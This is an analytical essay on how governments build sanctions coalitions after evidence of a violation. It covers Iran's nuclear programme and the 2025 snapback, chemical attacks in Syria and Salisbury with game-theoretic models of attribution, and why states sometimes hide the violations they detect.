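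Iran's next actions probably mattered more. At the talks on 1 October, its negotiators provisionally agreed to send 1,200 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, at least three-quarters of its declared stock, to Russia for further enrichment. France would then make it into fuel for a research reactor in Tehran. Iran backed out within weeks. In late November it announced ten more enrichment plants, and in February 2010 it began enriching to 20 per cent, much closer to weapons grade. On 1 March 2010, more than five months after Pittsburgh, Medvedev said publicly that he would consider sanctions. Parker quotes Dmitri Trenin, a Moscow analyst, as saying that the collapse of the fuel deal had convinced Russians that Iran was up to no good.

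Russia probably voted for Resolution 1929 more because it wanted good relations with Washington and was angry at Tehran, partly over the discovery of Fordow, than because it had traded its vote for concessions. There is some evidence of a trade: the resolution banned the sale of eight categories of heavy weapons to Iran, and Russian negotiators made sure that the ban did not cover the S-300. But within two days of the vote Moscow was signalling that it would not deliver the missiles, and it later cancelled the contract. It probably would not have done so if it had voted for sanctions mainly to save the sale.

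### Did it move China?

The evidence that bargaining secured support for sanctions is much stronger for China. Its foreign ministry spoke against sanctions the day before the Pittsburgh announcement, and China did not join serious talks on a new resolution until 24 March 2010, 180 days after the announcement. According to The Diplomat's *China's Troubling Iran Ties* (2010), China agreed only once the draft largely spared its purchases of Iranian oil and its sales of gasoline, weapons and consumer goods to Iran. RSIS (2010), a Singapore research institute, lists further concessions, including an exemption for Chinese companies from future American sanctions.

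Washington also tried to ease China's worries about oil. Secretary of State Hillary Clinton visited Saudi Arabia and Qatar in February 2010, and the Jamestown Foundation's *Shifting Sands in the Gulf* interprets the trip as an effort to assure Beijing that Gulf producers would replace any lost Iranian oil. AFP's *Saudi plays down oil incentive for China on Iran sanctions* (2010) reported that the Saudi foreign minister said publicly that the Chinese needed no suggestions from his country. But the Jamestown Foundation's *Hobson's Choice* maintains that the Saudis had already promised China as much oil as it needed.

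According to the same analysis, Iran supplied over 16 per cent of China's imported oil in early 2009, 10.6 per cent in August and 6.3 per cent in January 2010. More than half of the decline had therefore happened before Fordow was announced. By the time of the negotiations, sanctions threatened China's energy supply less than they would have a year earlier, whatever Beijing thought of the new plant.

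China had done the same with the earlier resolutions, voting for each while resisting anything that would hurt its trade. Crisis Group, a conflict research organization, thought China did not want to look like an outlier as major nuclear summits approached. If so, disclosure may have influenced China indirectly. It made Russia's opposition to sanctions harder to sustain, and once Russia stopped opposing them, China would have been the only permanent member still doing so.

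Resolution 1929 received 12 votes, fewer than any of the three earlier rounds of sanctions, even though the evidence was now clearer. Brazil and Turkey, which voted against it, did not deny that Fordow existed. They had negotiated their own version of the fuel deal with Tehran on 17 May, and the five permanent members and Germany finalised the sanctions draft the next day.

### Oil and banks

Resolution 1929 tightened controls on Iranian banking and urged states to inspect suspicious cargo, but it did not restrict oil sales. The United States and the European Union went further. In July 2010, a new American law threatened penalties for foreign companies that sold gasoline to Iran and foreign banks that dealt with blacklisted Iranian banks. Later that month, the European Union imposed bans on new energy investment and on equipment for refining and for oil and gas production, as IPS's *As Sanctions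 Rise, China Steps Deeper Into Iran* (2010) reported.

The harshest measures followed another disclosure in November 2011, when the IAEA published evidence, some of it from member states' intelligence, that Iran had worked on designing a nuclear weapon. Russia objected to the agency's use of such material and by then opposed any further UN sanctions. The EU agreed in January 2012 to stop buying Iranian oil, and the United States threatened to cut off foreign banks that did business with Iran's central bank. Iranian oil exports had roughly halved by 2013.

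The threat to foreign banks worked like the penalty for staying out of the coalition in the game with shared benefits. A bank in Seoul or Mumbai had to choose between business with Iran and access to the American financial system, and its choice did not depend on its government's view of Fordow. The United States could therefore use the size of its economy to widen the coalition without persuading anyone about the evidence.

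### What the powers agreed on in 2025

Under the 2015 Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, Iran limited its enrichment to 3.67 per cent and the Security Council lifted its sanctions. President Trump left the deal in 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the evidence showed that Iran was complying, as CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019) points out. Iran then began to exceed the limits openly, eventually enriching uranium to up to 60 per cent. According to the IAEA, it had 440.9 kilograms of this uranium by June 2025, enough for ten bombs if enriched further.

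The board's finding of 12 June instead concerned undeclared nuclear material and activities at three places, according to the text of the resolution, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The places had been part of a secret programme that lasted until the early 2000s. Iran had kept material or contaminated equipment at one of them, Turquzabad, until 2018 and then moved it to an unknown location. Iran insisted that it had declared everything. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against the finding and 11 other members abstained, according to DW.

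Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States soon joined in. Iran then shut inspectors out of the damaged plants. The agency believes that more than 200 kilograms of the 60 per cent uranium remain at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, but it cannot verify this without access.

### How the sanctions came back

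The 2015 deal included a procedure called "snapback", which reversed the usual effect of the veto. If a participant complained of "significant non-performance", the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to continue the sanctions relief, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany complained on 28 August 2025. They had to act before 18 October, when the procedure was due to expire.

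Two proposals to extend the sanctions relief failed for lack of votes, so no veto was needed. The first, on 19 September, got four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions, according to CGTN's *UN Security Council fails to extend Iran sanctions relief* (2025). A week later, Russia and China proposed a six-month delay, which failed by the same numbers. Only Algeria and Pakistan voted with them, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2025). The sanctions returned the next evening, New York time.

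Russia's ambassador said that there had been no snapback and would be none. He and his allies raised three legal objections. The first was that governments that had broken the deal could not use its remedies. The United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions* records that Russia and China stressed the American withdrawal, while France answered that it had never violated its own obligations. The second objection was that the Europeans had skipped the deal's dispute procedure, which allows 35 days to settle a complaint, according to Telangana Today (2025). The third was that, if the snapback was invalid, every UN measure against Iran had ended on 18 October. The Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.'s report on expired resolution 2231* (2026) describes a letter of 2 December 2026 in which Iran repeated this argument.

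None of these objections depends on how much uranium Iran had enriched. Russia's ambassador accused Western governments of distorting facts about the programme, but his case against the sanctions would be the same if he accepted every IAEA measurement. Russia and China voted to report Iran to the Council in February 2006, when it had barely begun to enrich, but voted against doing so in September 2026, when its last verified stock was close to weapons grade. Proof of Iran's enrichment could not outweigh what had changed over those twenty years: the United States had abandoned the 2015 deal and bombed Iran, and Russia had come to rely on Iranian-designed drones in Ukraine.

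### Who applies them

The restored resolutions require every UN member to stop arms deals with Iran, block missile technology and freeze listed assets. Within two days, the European Union also restored its own bans on Iranian oil and its freeze on the central bank's assets. Turkey, which had voted against Resolution 1929, froze the assets of people and companies on the UN's lists. China, by far the largest buyer of Iranian oil, could keep buying it without breaking the UN rules because they had never covered oil.

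Russia and China treat the sanctions as void and have kept the UN from supervising them. The sanctions committee has had no chair throughout 2026. Diplomats told The National that the two countries had rejected all eight experts whom UN officials proposed for a monitoring panel (*Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran*, 2026). On 17 September, Russia and China vetoed a one-year extension of the panel, although 11 Security Council members supported it. Britain's ambassador accused Russia of helping Iran evade the sanctions.

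Most Council members therefore side with the Europeans, but the two that refuse are among the countries best able to supply Iran with arms and technology. Other governments face a version of the sanctioning game in which they are unsure what the law requires, because each can see that two permanent members deny there are any sanctions to obey.

The sanctions' effects are hard to measure because war between the United States and Iran broke out again on 28 February 2026 and brought a naval blockade. The board's decision in September to report Iran has not helped the Council agree. At the board's November meeting, Russia, China and Iran jointly declared that dialogue was the only practical way forward. France has said it will study how to enforce the sanctions. NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* (2026) mentions one possibility, a monitoring team outside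 the UN like the one that took over from the North Korea panel.

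## Chemical attacks where the culprit was disputed: Syria and Salisbury

It was clear who owned the enrichment plant at Fordow, but a chemical attack leaves victims and traces of poison, and often nothing that identifies the attacker. During Syria's civil war, government forces repeatedly used chlorine gas and the nerve agent sarin, while their ally Russia blamed rebels or called the attacks staged. International inspectors eventually published detailed findings against the government, but the Security Council never imposed sanctions over them. In March 2018, someone poisoned a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia on largely secret evidence, and 22 days after the attack its allies began coordinated expulsions of Russian diplomats.

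### Ghouta

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin struck Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus, and killed an estimated 1,400 people. UN inspectors were already in the capital to investigate earlier allegations. Their mandate allowed them to establish whether anyone had used chemical weapons, but not to identify the culprit. On 16 September they reported "clear and convincing evidence" of sarin. They also published the direction from which some of the rockets had come, and outside analysts traced their paths back towards government bases. Russia maintained that rebels had fired the rockets to draw in Western forces.

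The United States blamed the Syrian government on 30 August, in an assessment that relied partly on intercepted messages it did not release. The day before, the British parliament had voted against military action by 285 to 272, after a debate in which members repeatedly brought up the false intelligence on Iraq. President Obama asked Congress to approve air strikes and seemed likely to lose the vote. On 9 September Russia suggested that Syria give up its chemical weapons instead. Syria agreed because of Russian and American pressure and because it wanted to avert the strikes, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026).

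On 27 September, 37 days after the attack, the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2118, which required Syria to destroy its stockpile. The resolution condemned the attack without naming the attacker, so Russia could vote for it while still blaming the rebels. Because it named no attacker, it also penalized nobody for the attack itself. The Council promised to impose measures if Syria broke the agreement, but this would take another vote, as with its later promise on North Korean missiles.

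Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, as Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* recounts. Other countries helped destroy what Syria handed over, but inspectors could never confirm that the declaration was complete.

### Khan Shaykhun and the joint panel

Reports of chlorine attacks began again in 2014. An OPCW fact-finding mission could confirm them but, like the inspectors at Ghouta, could not name a culprit. In August 2015 the Security Council unanimously created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, a panel run by the UN and the OPCW that could name those responsible. By October 2016 the panel had blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks and the Islamic State group for one attack with mustard gas.

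Britain, France and the United States then proposed to blacklist 11 Syrians and 10 organisations and to ban helicopter sales to the Syrian government. On 28 February 2017 nine Council members voted in favour, the minimum needed to pass, but Russia and China vetoed the draft. Bolivia also voted against it, and Egypt, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan abstained.

On 4 April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Three days later the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the air base it believed the attack had come from. Later that month it froze the assets of 271 employees of the Syrian agency that developed chemical weapons, and in July the European Union blacklisted 16 Syrian officers and scientists. Both acted before the joint panel reported on 26 October.

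The panel said it was "confident" that the Syrian government was responsible. Part of its evidence was that by-products in samples from Khan Shaykhun matched sarin made from Syria's own stock of the main ingredient, which the government had handed over in the 2013 disarmament. But the panel had not visited the town, which it considered too dangerous, and Russia used this to dismiss the finding.

Russia had vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate two days before the report came out, arguing that the Council should read the report first. After reading it, Russia vetoed two more attempts, including a Japanese proposal for a 30-day extension that won 12 votes. The mandate lapsed in November. Revill and colleagues observe that improvised arrangements are easier to attack when political tension is high. This one also needed regular renewal, which let Russia end it after the panel blamed a Russian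 ally.

### The OPCW starts naming culprits

In April 2018 a chlorine attack hit Douma, another town in Ghouta. The United States again responded with air strikes (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*), this time with Britain and France. In June the OPCW's member states voted by 82 to 24 to let the organisation name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Such decisions require a two-thirds majority of the members voting at the OPCW's conference, and no member has a veto.

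The Investigation and Identification Team had issued five reports on seven cases by January 2026. The latest concerned Kafr Zeita, where a chlorine cylinder dropped from a helicopter injured 35 named people on 1 October 2016. More than nine years after the attack, the team found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the Syrian air force was responsible, according to The Brussels Times' *OPCW implicates Syrian air force as EU condemns chemical weapon attacks* (2026). That is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would require.

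In its first report, in April 2020, the team blamed the air force for three attacks on Ltamenah in March 2017. The OPCW gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons involved, but Syria did not comply. In April 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. Public attribution had led to a joint penalty, but the penalty took four years and required no sacrifice from the governments that imposed it.

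President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors search freely. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared munitions, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* adds that some of the bombs matched those used at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun. The discovery does not show who fired the rockets at Ghouta in 2013, but it makes the claim that rebels built them much harder to believe. As with Yeltsin's admission about Sverdlovsk, the best evidence came after the government responsible had lost power. The United Nations' *'Momentous Discovery' Marks 'Major Leap Forward' in Accountability for Syria's Chemical Weapons* records that Russia's delegate nevertheless told the Security Council that the OPCW had long ago compromised itself and was rushing to "assign blame". In July the OPCW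 restored Syria's vote.

### What Britain could prove about Salisbury

Sergei Skripal was a former officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, who had spied for Britain. On 4 March 2018 he and his daughter Yulia collapsed in Salisbury. British scientists identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that the Soviet Union had developed in secret. On 12 March Prime Minister Theresa May told Parliament that Russia had either carried out the attack or lost control of the nerve agent, and she demanded an explanation. Two days later she said that Russia had given none and was to blame for the attack.

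Britain invited the OPCW to test the poison. The OPCW's inspectors used their own equipment, took blood from the victims and samples from contaminated places, and kept all the samples in their custody. Two laboratories analysed the environmental samples and two others analysed the blood. The OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018) confirmed Britain's identification and described the chemical as very pure, but did not name it in public. In a statement circulated by the United Nations (2018), Russia complained that Britain was hiding the name. But Britain had asked the OPCW to send the full report to every member state, including Russia, so any of them could examine the chemistry.

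None of this identified the attacker. Britain's ambassador to the OPCW, Wilson (2018), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Peter Wilson*, acknowledged that neither the British analysis nor the OPCW's had found the country or laboratory of origin. He argued instead that only Russia had the means, the experience and the motive. Much of the case rested on intelligence:

| Claim | Main evidence | Who could check it |
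|---|---|---|
| Someone used a very pure Novichok | Blood and environmental samples | Every OPCW member, through the full report |
| Russia had made small amounts of Novichok within the past decade | Intelligence | Only governments with sources of their own |
| Russia had studied putting nerve agents on door handles, where British scientists found the most poison | Intelligence about the programme, samples from Skripal's front door | The programme: only governments with sources of their own |
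| Russia had a motive | Skripal's conviction for espionage, and GRU hacking of his daughter's email accounts | The conviction: anyone. The hacking: only governments with sources of their own |
| Two particular Russians carried out the attack | Travel records and camera footage, released in September 2018 | Largely anyone |

The Russian embassy in London dismissed the case as speculation and "unverifiable" intelligence, TASS reported. Outsiders indeed could not verify the intelligence, but Russia's own explanations kept changing, and Wilson counted more than 30 of them.

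### The expulsions

Britain expelled 23 Russian diplomats on 14 March. The next day its national security adviser briefed NATO's governing council, and the leaders of the United States, France and Germany joined Theresa May in a statement blaming Russia. On 22 March, EU leaders discussed the attack. On 26 March, 18 countries announced they would expel more than 100 Russians between them, according to the UK government's *Novichok nerve agent use in Salisbury* (2018).

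The final number was higher, at more than 120 expulsions from 26 countries besides Britain, according to Chatham House, a London research institute. NATO expelled seven more from Russia's mission. The United States accounted for about half, with 60 expulsions, and closed the Russian consulate in Seattle. Ukraine expelled 13, and Canada, Germany, France and Poland expelled four each, according to CTV News' *List of countries expelling Russian diplomats*. Most of the others expelled one or two. New Zealand's government said it had looked for Russian spies to expel and found none.

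All 28 EU members condemned the attack, but EEAS's *Salisbury attack* (2018), from the EU's diplomatic service, counted only 17 that had expelled Russian diplomats. Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Slovakia recalled their ambassadors for consultations instead. In the game with shared benefits, governments would free-ride in this way, because expelling diplomats, unlike joining a condemnation, usually means losing some of their own in Moscow.

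This coalition formed without public proof. The OPCW's inspectors had finished collecting samples only three days before the expulsions of 26 March, and the organisation published its summary on 12 April. Britain released the intelligence about door handles and hacked emails a day later. At a series of meetings before the expulsions, each ally could hear that the others accepted Britain's conclusion, and the allies then had a shared date for acting on it. This gave them something close to common knowledge of one another's intentions, although they could not check much of the evidence.

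Later evidence was much more public, but the joint penalties that followed were smaller. In September 2018 British prosecutors charged two Russians, and police published images of them in Salisbury. In January 2019 the EU blacklisted both men and two GRU chiefs. The United States went further on its own, restricting exports in August 2018 and lending a year later. In December 2025 a British public inquiry concluded that President Vladimir Putin must have ordered the attack, as Holden (2025) reported in *Putin authorised 2018 Novichok poisoning of ex-Russian spy Skripal, UK inquiry says*. Britain then sanctioned the entire GRU. By then, allies had already imposed far heavier sanctions on Russia over the war in Ukraine, so they had little left to add.

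### When the likeliest suspect takes the blame

A punisher that may have the wrong culprit faces a different problem from the one in the sanctioning game. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a single victim facing several possible attackers, at most one of which gets a chance to attack at a time. The victim then sees a signal, such as a piece of computer code or a chemical trace, and decides whom to punish, if anyone. The signal can lead the victim to see an attack that never happened, miss one that did, or blame the wrong party. In 1998, for example, American officials at first suspected Iraq of breaking into military computers, but the culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

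Suppose the army of Borland, the imaginary state with the suspicious plant, is fighting a rebel force, and nerve-agent shells keep landing on a village between them. Borland's neighbour Arda gains 1 by punishing the guilty party and loses 3 by punishing an innocent one, so it acts only when it is at least 75 per cent sure who is guilty. If Borland is responsible for four attacks in five and no evidence shows who fired, Arda is 80 per cent sure each time that Borland did it. It therefore punishes Borland after every attack, including those the rebels carried out.

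The rebels, who face no penalty, now have a reason to attack more. Once they are responsible for a third of the attacks, Arda is only 67 per cent sure of Borland's guilt and stops punishing anyone, so Borland has nothing to fear either. Baliga and colleagues show that, in general, when one attacker becomes more aggressive, the others look less suspicious and become more aggressive too. Attackers can exploit this. American officials say that the GRU used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics.

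Better information helps only if it changes what Arda does. Suppose the rebels are still responsible for a third of the attacks, and a laboratory offers a test that identifies the right party 55 per cent of the time. When the test points to Borland, Arda's confidence that Borland is responsible rises from 67 to 71 per cent, which is still too low for Arda to act. A test that is right 70 per cent of the time raises that figure to 82 per cent, so Arda punishes Borland after seven in ten of Borland's attacks, but also after three in ten of the rebels' attacks. Arda still doesn't punish the rebels, because it is only 54 per cent sure they are responsible even when the test points to them.

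The same test would have done harm earlier, when Arda was already 80 per cent sure of Borland's guilt and always punished it. A result pointing to the rebels would have cut that confidence to 63 per cent, and Borland would have gone unpunished after three in ten of its own attacks.

Baliga and colleagues give a similar example with one attacker, in which the victim learns to recognise a conclusive piece of code that appears in only a quarter of attacks. When the code is missing, the victim is less sure that there was an attack and retaliates less often, so the chance that the attacker strikes rises from a quarter to a third. Governments that come to expect conclusive proof may likewise treat merely good evidence as a reason for doubt.

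Detecting more attacks can also backfire if the victim cannot tell who made them. In another of their examples, Iran learns to detect every Israeli cyberattack, but a third of them appear to come from Saudi Arabia. Iran is no longer sure enough to punish either country, and both attack whenever they can. This is a reason to doubt the value of inspectors who are allowed to confirm a chemical attack but not to say who was responsible, although in Syria their findings also supported the disarmament.

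### Why the allies acted over Salisbury

In the model, how confident a government must be before punishing a suspect depends on how much it would lose by being wrong. This may be one reason the allies acted so readily, since expelling a few suspected spies by mistake does limited damage. Russia was also by far the most likely suspect. But in the model, mild penalties can weaken deterrence overall, because a victim unsure of the culprit will use them in place of harsher ones.

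Each government could also expel Russian diplomats without a vote, whether or not Portugal or Japan did the same. In the Security Council, where Russia has a veto, Britain got no further over Salisbury than it had over Syria. The OPCW's executive council was also divided. On 4 April 2018 it rejected Russia's proposal for a joint investigation by 15 votes to 6, with 17 members abstaining. Almost all the countries that expelled diplomats were in NATO or the EU, or hoped to join one of them. Australia was the main exception.

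The contrast with Syria therefore partly reflects the institutions involved. Western governments also punished Syria outside the Council, relying on their own intelligence. By 2013 they had already imposed most of the easy penalties. The EU had stopped buying Syrian oil in 2011, and about a dozen countries had expelled Syrian diplomats in 2012 over a massacre at Houla. When the EU blacklisted the four Russians in January 2019, it put five Syrians and their weapons agency on the same list.

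An older poisoning also suggests that evidence was not decisive. In 2006 assassins killed Alexander Litvinenko, another former Russian intelligence officer, in London with polonium, which left a radioactive trail through hotels and aircraft. British prosecutors named a suspect, but Russia refused to hand him over. The public evidence was stronger than anything Britain had released about Salisbury by March 2018, yet Britain expelled only a few diplomats and its allies did not follow. By 2018 Russia had annexed Crimea and interfered in an American election, so the allies had many more reasons to punish it.

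Baliga and colleagues assume that the victim always wants to punish the guilty party and is only unsure who that is. Russia did not want to punish Assad even if he was guilty, so better evidence could not have won its vote. Evidence was more likely to persuade governments with no strong stake, such as the three that abstained in February 2017. The number of OPCW members voting against action fell from 24 in 2018 to 15 in 2021, after OPCW investigators had blamed the Syrian air force for the first time. The two votes were on different questions, so the drop is only weak evidence that the finding changed minds, and 34 members still abstained.

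## Violations that the detecting government chose not to reveal

Governments that discover a violation sometimes keep it secret, even when the violator is not an ally. They may fear that publicity would encourage other states to break the same rule, or that it would expose a spy or a satellite's capabilities. Either way, other states get no chance to join in a penalty. By contrast, Britain shared what evidence it could after the Salisbury attack so that other governments would believe its accusation.

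### How publicity can weaken a rule

In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), the political scientists Carnegie and Carson argue that exposing violations can weaken a rule as well as strengthen it, and they describe two ways the weakening can happen. Scholars of international institutions have mostly assumed that exposure strengthens a rule, because states can then organise punishment and trust that they will hear about any cheating.

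Revealing violations may encourage more of them through what has been called the pessimism mechanism. Sociologists noticed decades ago that people obey many social rules partly because they overestimate how many others do. Similarly, a government that learns of several secret nuclear programmes may conclude that the ban is weaker than it thought and that breaking it would do little harm to its own reputation. This can happen even if the violators are neither nearby nor hostile. The effect should be greatest when a rule is new, and it disappears if states already assume that cheating is common.

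Under the threat mechanism, a state that learns of a rival's new weapon builds one in self-defence. The mechanism depends on who the violator is and whether the violation endangers others. It matters more for arms control and ceasefires than for human rights treaties, because a government that abuses its own citizens often poses little danger to its neighbours.

### A game with an enforcer, a violator and an observer

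Carnegie and Carson combine these ideas in a game with three players. Suppose that Borland may build a nuclear weapon, that Arda's intelligence service would detect it, and that Borland's neighbour Delmark would not. The game has five steps:

1. Borland learns whether a weapon would benefit it a lot or a little, and decides whether to build one.
2. If Borland builds one, Arda finds out and learns whether it has the leverage to punish Borland severely or only mildly.
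3. Arda publishes its evidence or hides it. Hiding it has a small cost.
4. If Arda publishes, Borland either gives up the weapon and escapes punishment, or keeps it and accepts the penalty.
5. Delmark decides whether to build a weapon too. If Arda has published nothing, Delmark cannot tell whether Borland is innocent or Arda is hiding something.

Arda wants as few violators as possible. It cannot invent a violation, because the others believe only evidence. Its best choice depends on what it expects the other two to do:

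| | Borland would back down | Borland would not back down |
|---|---|---|
| Delmark would not copy Borland | Publish | Publish |
| Delmark would copy Borland | Publish | Hide |

Suppose Arda has evidence that Borland has built a banned weapon, and Delmark might build one too if it found out. Arda should hide the evidence only if publishing it would leave two violators instead of one, which would happen if Borland kept the weapon and Delmark copied it. If Borland would give up the weapon once exposed, Delmark would no longer have a reason to build one, so Arda should publish. If Borland would keep the weapon but Delmark would not copy it, Arda gains nothing by hiding the evidence.

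Hiding a violation works only while Delmark is reassured by hearing of none. Suppose, with numbers that are not Carnegie and Carson's, that complying is worth 3 to Delmark. Having its own weapon is worth 2 if Borland has none and 6 if Borland has one, because Delmark then needs it for defence. Delmark loses 1 by arming needlessly and 3 by staying unarmed when Borland has a weapon, so it complies as long as it thinks the chance that Borland has one is below 25 per cent.

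Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that Borland wants a weapon enough to build one, and a 50 per cent chance that Arda could make Borland back down. In 15 per cent of cases Arda publishes the evidence and Borland gives up the weapon, in another 15 per cent Arda hides the evidence, and in 70 per cent there is nothing to find. When Delmark hears nothing, the chance of a hidden weapon is 15 in 85, or about 18 per cent, so Delmark complies. If Arda could make Borland back down only 10 per cent of the time, the chance of a hidden weapon would rise to 28 per cent. Delmark would then arm itself, even though its neighbour would usually have no weapon.

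Carnegie and Carson's game-theoretic model covers only the threat mechanism. To keep the model simple, they assume that the value a state places on complying does not depend on how many others comply. But the pessimism mechanism works by changing that value, so the evidence for it has to come from what officials wrote.

### Thirteen nuclear programmes

Carnegie and Carson tested the prediction with declassified American intelligence assessments and policy papers. The United States was the strongest supporter of the ban on new nuclear arsenals, and it often knew things that the IAEA did not, because until 1991 the agency's inspectors checked only sites that states had declared.

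The study covers 13 cases, counting Iraq twice, of secret nuclear weapons programmes that were active after 1967 in states that had not yet tested or announced a weapon. It leaves out Iran because its case was still open, Yugoslavia because key American documents remained secret, and Syria because the United States knew no more than other governments. It includes states outside the NPT, such as Israel and India, on the grounds that other governments expected them to follow the norm anyway, so some of the cases are breaches of a norm and not of a treaty.

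For each case, they used internal American assessments to judge whether officials expected the violator to back down. They rated the risk of copying as high if officials thought more than one other state would respond by building nuclear weapons or hosting an ally's, or if the norm was still in its fragile first decade. They then recorded whether Washington had revealed or hidden what it knew:

| | Officials expected the violator to back down | Officials did not expect it to back down |
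|---|---|---|
| Low risk of copying | Revealed: Algeria, Libya | Revealed: Argentina, Brazil |
| High risk of copying | Revealed: Iraq after 1990, North Korea, South Korea, Taiwan | Hidden: India, Iraq before 1990, Israel, Pakistan, South Africa |

All 13 cases fit the prediction, but a simpler rule, that Washington hid every programme it thought it could not stop, would explain 11 of them. Only Argentina and Brazil suggest that the risk of copying also mattered, and Carnegie and Carson describe those two cases as closely linked. The same researchers coded both the officials' expectations and the outcomes from much the same files, so knowing how a case turned out could have influenced how they read the earlier assessments.

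The pattern also distorts any comparison between public and hidden violations. Washington already expected the violator to give in to pressure in six of the eight cases it revealed, and to resist in all five it hid. Pressure would therefore seem to work better in the public cases even if publicity had no effect.

### Israel, South Korea and Brazil

By 1969 American officials believed that Israel had nuclear weapons or was very close to having them. Documents in *President Nixon Overrode Near Consensus of Senior U.S. Officials* (Burr and Cohen, 2014) show that senior Pentagon officials wanted to pressure Israel, and that the administration considered delaying delivery of Phantom fighter jets. In July the deputy defence secretary, David Packard, warned that doing nothing "would involve us in a conspiracy with Israel".

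Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, thought no Israeli prime minister could give up the weapons. On 19 July, in *Memorandum from Henry Kissinger to President Nixon, 'Israeli Nuclear Program'* (Kissinger, 1969), he suggested that the United States pursue the more modest aim of persuading Israel to keep secret whatever it had. He reasoned that the programme would have no international consequences until it became public.

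Other officials described both mechanisms in the theory. One wrote that Arab states might ask for Soviet nuclear protection until they could build their own weapons. State Department planners warned that a known Israeli arsenal would make other countries capable of building nuclear weapons more likely to choose them and less likely to sign the NPT, which had opened for signature the year before.

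Nobody expected to keep Israel's nuclear weapons entirely secret from Arab governments. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, had publicly warned of a possible Israeli bomb in 1960, and American planners assumed that news would leak out until people took the weapons for granted. Kissinger wanted to stop Israeli possession from becoming an "established international fact", in effect to keep a shared suspicion from becoming common knowledge. Egypt could ask Moscow for nuclear protection on suspicion alone, but Moscow would find it harder to refuse once everyone accepted that the weapons existed. Fox News' *Newly released documents show Nixon White House concerns about Israeli nukes* quotes papers in which American officials thought the Soviets might "have an incentive not to know".

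Nixon decided against using the jets as leverage and met the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, alone on 26 September 1969. Kissinger later reminded Nixon in a memo that he had stressed to Meir that Israel must not test a nuclear weapon or visibly introduce one. The *New York Times* reported in July 1970 that Washington assumed Israel had the bomb, but Carnegie and Carson found no sign that the administration had authorised the leak.

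US officials were just as worried that other states would follow suit when they discovered in 1975 that South Korea was working towards a nuclear weapon. A National Security Council paper warned about the effect on Japan and North Korea. But this time they thought they could stop the programme. The United States protected South Korea, was its largest trading partner and gave it $225 million a year in military aid. The embassy in Seoul recommended a "direct, early, and firm approach".

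Washington threatened to cut the aid and to withhold loans for nuclear power. It spoke privately to countries that might sell South Korea nuclear technology, and officials leaked the story to American newspapers. In January 1976 South Korea suspended talks on buying a plant to extract plutonium, and in December it suspended the whole programme. Carnegie and Carson count this as publicity because their definition includes private briefings and authorised leaks. But Washington never openly accused South Korea, and it needed help only from the few countries that could sell the equipment, so the case is better evidence for informing the relevant governments than for informing everyone.

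American intelligence concluded in 1983 that Brazil could produce highly enriched uranium by the mid-1990s and would resist any American pressure to stop. Argentina was the only neighbour likely to respond, but it had discussed nuclear matters with Brazil on and off since 1967, and American analysts saw the two countries as rivals more than enemies. The United States therefore did not hide the programme, but no broad coalition formed against it. The Soviet Union also opposed Brazil's plans, while West Germany and China helped Brazil. American pressure annoyed Brazil and Argentina enough to encourage them to cooperate. Brazil dismantled the programme in 1990.

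Officials also applied this reasoning to nuclear proliferation in general. In 1975 the CIA argued that if new nuclear states kept their status ambiguous, other states would be reacting to suspicion instead of certainty. A 1985 intelligence assessment concluded that the norm might become "psychologically harder to breach the longer it persists overtly unbroken". The pessimism mechanism therefore has reasonable support as a description of what American officials believed, but American files cannot show whether other governments would have lost faith in the rule.

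### Protecting the source

A government may want a violator punished but still withhold its evidence, because publishing the evidence would reveal how it was collected. Carnegie and Carson call this a disclosure dilemma in *Secrets in Global Governance*. During the wars in the former Yugoslavia, Germany released drone photographs of mass graves, and Serbian leaders responded by having the graves dug up and the remains scattered. American officials also came to regret publishing their reconnaissance photographs during the Cuban missile crisis. In a 1963 memo, the CIA warned that the Soviets would now know "exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future".

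A government can sometimes disclose a violation without harming its ability to collect intelligence. The target may already know about the collection method, or may lack the money or skill to avoid it. A government also loses little by revealing information that is about to leak anyway.

Carnegie and Carson identify two problems with removing the sensitive details before publication. Other governments or inspectors often need those details to act, and an accusation without them is hard to believe because the accuser usually has an interest in the outcome. In late 2012, for example, the Associated Press published a document said to show Iranian calculations of a nuclear weapon's yield. Foreign Policy (2012) pointed out that the document could not strengthen the case against Iran, because outsiders knew too little about it.

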